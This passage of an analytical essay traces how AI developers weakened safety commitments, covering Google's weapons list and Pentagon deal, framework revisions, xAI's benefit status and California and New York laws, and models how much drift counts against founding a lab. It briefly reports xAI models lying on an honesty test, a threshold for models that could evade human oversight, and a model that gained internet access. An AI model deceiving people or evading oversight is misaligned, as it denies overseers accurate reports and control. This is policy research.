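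This gave Google a defensible reason not to call a second meeting, because an outside board has to learn a company's secrets to be useful. But Google could have looked for members who were unlikely to start a competitor.

DeepMind's leaders also negotiated with Google for greater legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Hassabis, quoted by Kirsch, said he chose to take the energy that had gone into "the trustless negotiation" and "put it into creating real trust". He also said that "safety isn't about governance structures".

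This argument has some merit. OpenAI's directors had complete legal control in November 2023 and still lost within five days, so formal rights are of little use to people who can't get anyone to cooperate. An executive whom Google's leaders trust might prevent more bad decisions in private than an outside board could veto. But nobody outside the company can check whether he does, and trust between particular people may not survive their departure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind, and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company.

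### The list of forbidden uses

Google made its best-known promise about weapons under pressure from its staff. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google abandoned the project. That June it published its AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

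- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies mainly intended to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind also signed a public pledge that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

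In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

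This is a serious argument, because if armies are going to use AI anyway, people in a democracy might well want their own army to have the best AI, from a careful supplier. But rivalry between countries isn't evidence that AI weapons or mass surveillance have become less dangerous. Google also replaced a flat rule with its own judgement. An engineer whose manager asked for a targeting system could point to the word "weapons" in the old list, but under the new principles would have to argue that this particular system would do more harm than good. The change is therefore drift, although people who think democracies need such weapons may welcome it.

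### The Pentagon deal

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto how the military used the models, according to Fortune (2026). Google had also agreed to modify its safety filters for the government. The networks are cut off from the internet, so Google can't see what users ask or what Gemini answers. A careful supplier is better than a careless one only if it keeps some influence over how its product is used, and Google gave up most of that influence.

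Google still turns down some military work. Around the same time, it withdrew from a $100 million competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Fortune reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to those Google accepted from the Pentagon, and that among AI developers only Anthropic had refused.

Turner spent two months trying to stop the deal. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also wrote a counter-proposal that included a body to review military uses. He wrote in Transformer that he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied. A few weeks later, he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), his longer account, he called Google's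 restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's.

This account is one-sided, since it comes from someone who resigned in protest. But Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal, and DeepMind's staff in Britain began campaigning for a union.

Hassabis has said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the ban on weapons. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant some deeper principle, such as weighing benefits against harms. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, because Google had a written rule against weapons in 2024 and didn't have one in 2026. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* takes the view that it would have been acceptable if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had overruled Hassabis, but not for Hassabis to pretend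 that nothing had happened.

Google's staff stopped a military contract in 2018 but failed to stop a much broader one in 2026. OpenAI's staff had won in 2023 because nearly all of them were ready to leave, whereas at DeepMind a few hundred people signed a petition and most of them stayed. Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses would also continue even if many of DeepMind's researchers resigned. Being part of a large company therefore makes a developer less vulnerable to pressure from its employees, so cautious employees are less able to hold it to its promises.

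Being part of Google should also make it easier for DeepMind to afford caution. Google doesn't have to raise money for DeepMind every few months, and could pay for a long pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could. But Google is under pressure to catch up. Axios reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models.

### Promising the seller and promising the public

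DeepMind's founders were in their strongest position on the day before they sold. They could still walk away, and Google wanted what they had.

Suppose a founder sells a company on condition that the buyer never uses its technology in weapons. Ten years later the buyer wants a military contract. The founder may have a right to sue, but she now works for the buyer, owns its shares and needs its computers for her research. Her staff can't sue because they weren't parties to the sale. The public can't complain that the buyer has broken the agreement, because nobody outside has read it. If the founder comes to agree with the buyer, or gets tired of arguing, there is nobody else to defend the condition.

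The founders of Ben & Jerry's did better than DeepMind's when they sold to Unilever, because their agreement created a lasting board that could sue the owner. The board eventually lost most of its disputes, but it delayed and embarrassed Unilever. DeepMind's ethics board might have played a similar role if it had kept meeting.

The AI Principles were public, so employees could quote them to managers, and journalists noticed when Google took the list down. But Google hadn't made the promise to any particular party, so it could withdraw it without anyone's consent. A promise to the seller of a company is harder to cancel, because both sides have to agree, but it is much easier to forget. Founders who want their conditions to last would do well to publish them and give an independent body the right to enforce them.

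### From "would" to "may" to nothing

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk without extra safeguards. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" its deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep it from reaching that level without safeguards.

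In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) weakened this in version 2.0, under which its response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough. Neither version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from that September, nor version 3.1 (2026) mentions a hold. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

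| | May 2024 | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Hold, or add other protocols | May hold | No hold mentioned; outside release requires acceptable risk |
| When to test | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning | Regularly | Before a new model's first outside release, and after important gains |
| Model that speeds up AI research | Could speed it up, for example threefold | Can speed it up or has done so, for example twofold | Has already sped it up substantially |
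| Security for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Levels defined but not yet assigned | Level 2 on RAND's security scale | Level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
| Who approves | Not stated | Bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | "The appropriate governance function" |

Under the current version, if a model reaches a critical level, Google won't release it outside the company until an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The same applies to the riskiest internal uses of a model that speeds up AI research. The rules for continuing to train such a model are much looser. Google requires adequate security, but it can decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

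Google can also count a release as adding little risk if another company already sells an equally capable model with weak filters. OpenAI has a similar rule but, unlike Google, promised to announce publicly when it uses it. Google treats safety as a collective problem because, it says, some safeguards do little for society unless every developer adopts them.

Under version 2.0, a model met the research threshold if it could double the pace of AI progress, even if Google hadn't yet used it that way. Now a model meets the threshold only after Google has used it and progress has sped up. Google sets an alert slightly below each critical level to give itself some warning, but it has removed the doubling figure and the word "can" from the threshold, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a model had met it.

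Other parts of the framework have improved. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In 2026 it added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for models that might be able to evade human oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed these thresholds and the stronger security. It also found the governance section thin, because Google doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

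Google never made a firm promise to pause. One critic wrote in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that the first version "doesn't contain commitments", and Google called the document exploratory. That version also let Google add protocols instead of stopping. Google had much less to give up than Anthropic gave up in 2026. But in March 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development as a common feature of such frameworks, and six months later Google removed its own conditions. The change log in version 3.1 doesn't explain why. The wording on pausing became weaker with each revision until it disappeared, which is mild drift from a weak commitment.

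In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier developers. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. He may well believe that only a joint pause would work, which would explain why Google's framework no longer mentions Google pausing on its own. But until the body exists, the proposal is no substitute for a pause by Google alone.

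### xAI's statement and its legal form

Musk founded xAI in 2023, after years of warning about AI and five years after he left OpenAI's board. He made the unusual argument that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. xAI can't break or drift from this argument as it could from a safety commitment, because it is a theory about how to design a safe AI and doesn't require the company to test a model, delay it or let anyone else inspect it.

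xAI's legal form was closer to a commitment. The company incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, aiming to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

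xAI dropped this status in 2024 without announcing it. The public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on company filings that the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had uncovered. According to a summary of CNBC's story on Dailymotion, xAI had never published the expected reports, and the group accused it of using the status for publicity before abandoning it. As late as May 2025 Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its own founding purpose.

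The lawyer's mistake was easy to make. In spring 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) discussed xAI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose structure reflected concerns about AI safety, though xAI had already given up its benefit status. The commitment can't have restrained the company much if law professors and the founder's own lawyer didn't notice it was gone.

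xAI could fairly reply that it gave up very little. Benefit status mostly permits directors to put a public purpose ahead of profit, and Musk controlled the company anyway. But the yearly report would have given outsiders something to check. xAI replaced it with nothing of the kind, and no discovery about AI could have made such a report unnecessary.

xAI's safety framework came late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI met that date only with a draft, which covered future models and not the ones it was already selling. It promised a finished version within three months, missed the deadline in May, and published one in August. In between, it released Grok 4, then its strongest model. A delay of three months is a small matter in itself, but xAI had chosen this deadline, and it kept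 releasing models after missing it.

xAI has also become part of a much larger company. It bought Musk's social network X in March 2025. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that summer. Musk had helped to start OpenAI because he didn't want a company like Google to own the most powerful AI. His own AI developer now belongs to a conglomerate of much the same kind.

Musk's control could in principle protect a promise, because investors would struggle to make him abandon one he cared about. The same is true of Anthropic's founders, but Anthropic also has written rules that outsiders can check its conduct against, and trustees who can object. xAI's benefit status was the only founding commitment that an outsider could have checked, and it lasted little more than a year. Dropping it was drift, but the commitment was so weak that we can learn little from its loss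 about how a careful developer becomes careless. There is not much evidence that xAI was ever more careful than its rivals.

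## What the cases share and what held

Nineteen of the promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI made have dates clear enough to compare. In the table, "charter" means a company's founding legal documents, so the principles OpenAI published as its Charter count as a statement. The last column gives the number of years between a company making a promise and first loosening it. A plus sign marks a promise that still stood in December 2026.

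| Developer | Promise | Made | Form | Main pressure | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share technology openly | Dec 2015 | Charter | Need for money; safety worries | Narrowed, July 2019 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI | Have no investors | Dec 2015 | Charter | Cost of computing | Dropped, March 2019 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | April 2018 | Statement | None yet | Never tested; missing from the 2026 principles | 8.7+ |
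| OpenAI | Cap investors' returns | March 2019 | Contract | Investors | Dropped, October 2025 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | Reserve AGI for the nonprofit | March 2019 | Contract | Investors | Dropped, October 2025 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit controls safety decisions | March 2019 | Charter | Investors | Kept; partly strengthened, October 2025 | 7.8+ |
| OpenAI | 20% of its chips for alignment | July 2023 | Statement | Competing products | Reportedly never kept | 0 |
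| OpenAI | Release only models of medium risk or lower | Dec 2023 | Policy | Rivals | Narrowed, April 2025; other rules added in 2026 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Sept 2023 | Policy | Rivals; cost | Narrowed, October 2024; dropped, February 2026 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Define each safety level before reaching the one below | Sept 2023 | Policy | Cost | Dropped, March 2025 | 1.5 |
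| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards against weapons | Sept 2023 | Policy | Cost; a release date | Narrowed for insiders, May 2025; otherwise kept | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Trust elects most directors | Sept 2023 | Charter | Investors; founders | Kept, slowly | 3.3+ |
| Anthropic | No autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | July 2025 | Contract | The Pentagon | Kept | 1.4+ |
| Google DeepMind | Independent ethics board | Jan 2014 | Contract | Fear of leaks | Lapsed after one meeting in 2015 | Under 2 |
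| Google DeepMind | No military use | Jan 2014 | Contract | Government demand | Apparently given up by April 2026 | At most 12.3 |
| Google DeepMind | List of forbidden uses | June 2018 | Policy | Government demand | Dropped, February 2025 | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Hold a model if safeguards are not ready | May 2024 | Policy | Rivals | Narrowed, February 2025; dropped, September 2025 | 0.8 |
| xAI | Benefit corporation with yearly reports | 2023 | Charter | None visible | Dropped, 2024 | About 1 |
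| xAI | Safety framework by February 2025 | May 2024 | Statement | Release schedule | Kept six months late | 0.8 |

### The routes that drift took

Fifteen of the nineteen promises did not fully hold, most often because of commercial pressure. Under that pressure, OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses about careless rivals in their frameworks. New investors mattered mainly at OpenAI, where Microsoft wanted an exclusive licence and later backers wanted ordinary shares. Restructuring ended OpenAI's profit caps and xAI's duty to report, and DeepMind's founders lost most of their bargaining power when they sold the company.

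Leadership turnover contributed less to the drift than one might expect. Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis all loosened, or defended loosening, promises they had helped to make. Many of the people who left, such as Sutskever, Leike and Toner, were those who might have objected to the changes.

### Whether the form of a promise matters

All five promises in safety frameworks loosened within twenty months, while OpenAI's profit caps lasted more than six years, but this comparison is unfair to the frameworks. Companies began writing them only in 2023, when rivals were close behind and the models were starting to look dangerous. The caps barely constrained OpenAI for years because its investors' returns were far below them, and no rival has yet come close enough to AGI to test the stop-and-assist clause.

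A fairer comparison uses only the ten promises made in 2023 or later. Seven were statements or policies, and none of those held in full. The other three were in charters or contracts, and two of them still stand, Anthropic's trust and its refusal to allow two military uses of Claude. But the contract did not protect the refusal, because the other party was the Pentagon, which wanted the prohibitions removed. Anthropic kept them by choice. Legal form therefore has one recent success, the trust, and one recent failure, xAI's benefit corporation status.

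A better predictor seems to be whether someone outside the company was able and willing to object. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of safety decisions after two attorneys general reviewed the plan to remove that control. Nobody outside xAI could defend its benefit status, and nobody outside Google could read the terms on which DeepMind's founders sold. This pattern has exceptions too, since the same attorneys general let OpenAI drop the caps.

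How much a developer stands to lose by keeping a promise may matter more than any of this. Google kept its list of forbidden uses for almost seven years and dropped it when governments wanted AI for national security. Anthropic kept its promise to pause for as long as the promise required only filters and ordinary security. The refusal to the Pentagon is the one clear case in the table of a developer keeping a promise after it had come to have a lot to lose by doing so.

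These patterns come from only four companies, and the nineteen promises are not independent. OpenAI's 2025 conversion accounts for two of the dropped promises, so dividing it differently would change the count. The companies may still drop the four promises that remain in place.

A bigger problem is that broken promises are easier to find than quietly kept ones, because they lead to lawsuits, leaked emails and open letters. Developers have probably kept many small promises about testing and reporting that nobody has written about, and including them would improve the developers' record. The column on pressure is also partly guesswork, since it relies on what companies said and when they acted.

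### The rest of the industry

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, including several that never claimed to be especially careful. Seven outside reviewers graded them on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI from a D. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

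The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. Meta did not present itself as the careful alternative to other developers, yet it loosened the same kind of pledge. The pressure to do so therefore probably acts on all developers, and those with safety-minded founders resisted it no better. They still did better overall. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an average score of 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 and Meta 1.32. A developer can therefore break its most important promise and remain well ahead of the industry in other ways.

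Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views might make every grade harsher, but they don't obviously favour one company over another. The survey is more likely to have distorted the ranking. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and they took the bottom four places. Perhaps careless companies ignore surveys, or perhaps the reviewers marked them down for lack of evidence. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer.

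Companies look better on an earlier set of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. All but one of the companies signed in 2023. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, against an average of 53%. xAI did not sign the commitments.

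These scores measure success narrowly, because a company earned a point by publishing evidence that it had done something. It earned nothing for a promise it kept without publishing evidence, which may be why eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. It also lost no points for contradicting itself. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

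The study also measures compliance at one moment, so it can't detect drift. A company that had halved its safety work since 2023 could get the same score as one that had doubled it. Despite its top score, OpenAI failed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, which matches the history of its own safety teams. Every other company except Google and Inflection also failed that indicator.

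The index and the table above both miss some cases in which a company kept its rule unchanged but didn't follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time.

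In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Critics thought this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully implemented. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability. Gallagher writes as a critic of all these companies, and some of their explanations may be right. But no outside body had the authority to judge them, so each company settled the dispute in its own favor by releasing its model.

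### Who pushed back

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the best record of preserving a promise, but they could act because OpenAI began as a charity. They had no such authority over Anthropic's trust or Google's weapons list.

Staff have pushed both for and against restraint. Google employees stopped the company's drone contract in 2018 but failed to stop its Pentagon deal in 2026. Between those events, OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to keep the company careful. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked for the freedom to warn outsiders. In an open letter quoted in a committee analysis for the California Assembly, they argued that companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They wrote from experience of one of the most bespoke structures in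 the industry.

Publicity can at least make a company explain itself, as Anthropic did after critics attacked it for dropping its promise to pause. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he chairs the institute and so is not an impartial judge.

Public scrutiny also depends on the commitments being published. In August 2026 the leading developers agreed to a voluntary arrangement for the government to review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the rules, including which models they cover. The arrangement is a new safety commitment, like the testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with the government in May, reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots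 toward safety* (2026). But if a company and the government later loosen secret rules, nobody else will be able to tell.

### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

California has gone furthest in turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance or punish staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

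Under SB 53, the developer still writes the framework and may rewrite it. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the statute does not define the term.

Under SB 53, a developer whose framework requires two months of outside testing before any release breaks the law if it releases a model after two weeks. If it first changes "two months" to "two weeks", it can apparently release the same model on the same day and explain the change afterwards. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "our rivals test for only two weeks" would seem to be enough. California can therefore punish a developer for breaking its framework, but not for weakening it. The law does create a record of drift, with a date and a stated reason. Nobody obtained such a record when xAI gave up its benefit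 status.

Even a breach costs a developer little in fines. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Companies can also choose which promises to make legally enforceable. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher calls "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The promise to pause stayed in the voluntary document, so Anthropic could drop it two months later without changing the binding one. OpenAI also keeps its compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. A cautious lawyer would advise this, and it suggests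 that making promises enforceable has a drawback, because companies then promise less.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance from 2030, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. The legislature left this requirement out of the final law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is built on the same idea. Large developers must publish frameworks and adhere to them, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. The state had planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. New York also adds an office within its financial regulator that will have the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power may matter more than the fines. If the office could use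 it to set a minimum for what frameworks contain, a developer could no longer rewrite its framework to fall below that minimum. It is too early to know whether the office can or will do this.

### The September statements and the White House accord

An agreement among rivals would remove the reason companies most often give for loosening their promises. On 12 September 2026 the heads of the main American developers seemed to move towards one. Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that over the next nine hours Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct.

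None of them committed to a speed, a date or a test that would show whether they had slowed down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know their talk of slowing down was a bid to capture regulators or an election stunt. The challenge was hostile but it was a reasonable test, and the companies have done poorly on it so far. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training eight days later, but only because a model had gained access to the internet. Anthropic told investors in October that most measures for slowing down would have to apply to the whole industry. Amodei had written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so even if every American developer signed up, careless rivals would still be a reason to hurry.

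On 29 September the companies signed a more definite agreement. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to put strong internal controls on their models, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

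*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies added in December. By 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

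A commitment to hire an auditor by a certain day is better than the 2023 White House commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised as vague and lacking any way to monitor them, because outsiders can at least check whether the company has done it. SB 53 might also help a little, because a developer that lied about its controls could be violating the law's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

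But the auditor will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the company will decide how to respond to unfavourable findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluators alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Among other things, somebody must be able to make the company fix what they find. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and still be waiting for its first report a year later without violating the accord's timetable.

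## How much drift should count against entry

Nobody worried about AI should found a careful developer that is certain to drift, though founding one might be an excellent idea if it could never drift. Real companies lie somewhere in between, and a small model can show how much drift it would take to make entry a bad idea.

### A small model

Suppose some safety-minded researchers are deciding whether to found a frontier developer. They need four estimates:

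- *p* is the chance that their company is still careful when the decisive steps come, such as training or releasing the first models that could cause a catastrophe.
- *b* is how much a careful company would reduce the risk of catastrophe at that point.
- *c* is how much their entry raises the risk whatever happens later, because it speeds up AI development and makes the competition fiercer.
- *d* is the further harm the company does if it has drifted by then.

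The net value of entering is *pb* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so the researchers should enter only if *p*, their chance of staying careful, is greater than (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *d*).

The chance *p* that a careful developer stays careful falls with time. If the decisive steps are *T* years away and the yearly drift rate is *r*, then *p* = e^(−*rT*). The drift rate is roughly the chance each year that a careful developer falls to the industry's ordinary standard.

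Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so these numbers are only illustrations. Let *b* be 3 percentage points of catastrophe risk, let *c* and *d* be 1 point each, and let the decisive steps be five years away. With a yearly drift rate of 0.1, *p* is 0.607 and the net value is 0.607 × 3 − 1 − 0.393 × 1, or about +0.43 points.

| Yearly drift rate | Chance of still being careful after five years | Net value of entering, in percentage points |
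|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +2.00 |
| 0.05 | 78% | +1.12 |
| 0.1 | 61% | +0.43 |
| 0.2 | 37% | −0.53 |
| 0.3 | 22% | −1.11 |

The researchers break even when *p* is 50%, or at a yearly drift rate of about 0.14. Even a rate of 0.1 removes almost four-fifths of the value entry would have if the company never drifted.

Timing matters as much as the rate. At a drift rate of 0.2, the researchers should stay out if the decisive steps are five years away, but if those steps are three years away, *p* is 55% and entering is worth +0.20. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore have some reason to worry less about drift. They also have more to lose from a bad forecast, because a company has longer to drift if powerful AI arrives later than its founders expected.

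### How large the benefits and costs might be

Some researchers would consider a benefit of 3 points far too small. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of effort the world might put into preventing AI systems from taking over. He estimated the risk of a takeover at 7% with the most effort and 75% with almost none.

One company cannot make all of that difference, since much of it depends on political will. But suppose a company has a one in ten chance of being the one that takes the decisive steps, and that its caution would cut the risk by 30 points if it did. Then *b* is 3.

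Stakes ten times higher than this would not by themselves strengthen the case for entering. If AI is dangerous enough for *b* to be 30, then speeding it up and adding an ordinary competitor are probably worse too. With *b* at 30 and *c* and *d* at 10, the break-even chance of staying careful is still 50%, because it depends only on the ratios between them.

Founders can easily underestimate *c* if they leave out what their staff would otherwise have done. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith compared the AI industry with and without Anthropic and preferred it with Anthropic. But he added that the comparison requires imagining all of the company's current staff doing something else. If some of its safety researchers would have worked for governments or nonprofits, the loss of that work counts toward *c*. He listed the concentration of talent at Anthropic among the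 arguments that the company might do more harm than good.

The harm from drift, *d*, includes damage that an ordinary company could not do. In April 2026, Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause would leave others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and embolden those who want to press ahead regardless. A company that never promised to pause can't discourage others by breaking that promise, and its critics would have been on their guard from the start.

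### Why an average chance of drift misleads

The model so far uses a single value for *p*. Founders who get that value by averaging over several possible futures will get the wrong answer if their company is most likely to drift in the futures where its caution would be most valuable.

Suppose they think two futures are equally likely. In the calm one, no rival is close behind, so the company has a 90% chance of staying careful, but its caution would reduce the risk by only 1 point because others are careful too. In the other, there is a fierce race, and caution would reduce the risk by 5 points, but the company has only a 30% chance of staying careful. The costs *c* and *d* are each 1 point in both futures.

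If the founders average across the two futures before multiplying, they get a 60% chance of staying careful and a benefit of 3 points. They multiply these to get an expected benefit of 1.8 and conclude that entry is worth 1.8 − 1 − 0.4 = +0.4. But the expected benefit is 0.9 in the calm future (0.9 × 1) and 1.5 in the race (0.3 × 5), which averages to 1.2. Entry is therefore worth 1.2 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the founders would enter when they should stay out.

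There is good reason to expect this pattern. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that once a company has decided the race is better if it takes part, "you can never decide not to race". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for halting frontier development, said that as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive in the future reneged when the time came. His one exception was Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google had agreed to an ethics board.

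Yudkowsky's rule is too sweeping, since Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon what it wanted was also expensive. But people much friendlier to Anthropic share part of his concern. Carlsmith is wary of arguments for the company that rely on it doing good things that would significantly hurt it commercially, especially if the harm would be crippling. He also wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

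The best answer is that a company can still be careful in a race without slowing down. The AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. In 2026 he no longer thought they could plausibly do so, and believed that racing gave most people alive their best chance of a good outcome. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him about slowdowns and said the company had misjudged how promising the political environment would be.

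On this view, the founders in the example were too harsh on themselves. If a company that keeps racing can still count as careful, its chance of staying careful might be 60% instead of 30%. Its caution would be worth less, perhaps 3 points instead of 5, because it would no longer include slowing down. Entry would then be worth about +0.1. Whether entry comes out positive or negative can therefore depend on whether a company must be willing to stop to count as careful.

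### How little the record fixes the drift rate

Suppose someone follows several careful developers for a total of ten company-years and sees one of them drift. That gives an estimated drift rate of 0.1 a year, but one event is very little evidence. If drift occurs at random and at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.003 to 0.56 a year. The chance of staying careful for five years could then be anywhere from 99% down to 6%. With the values in the table above, entry could be worth anywhere from about +1.9 points down to −1.8.

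The real record is even harder to use, because people can reasonably disagree about what to count. Here are two ways of counting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. (xAI is left out because there is little sign that it was ever more careful than its rivals.)

| | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
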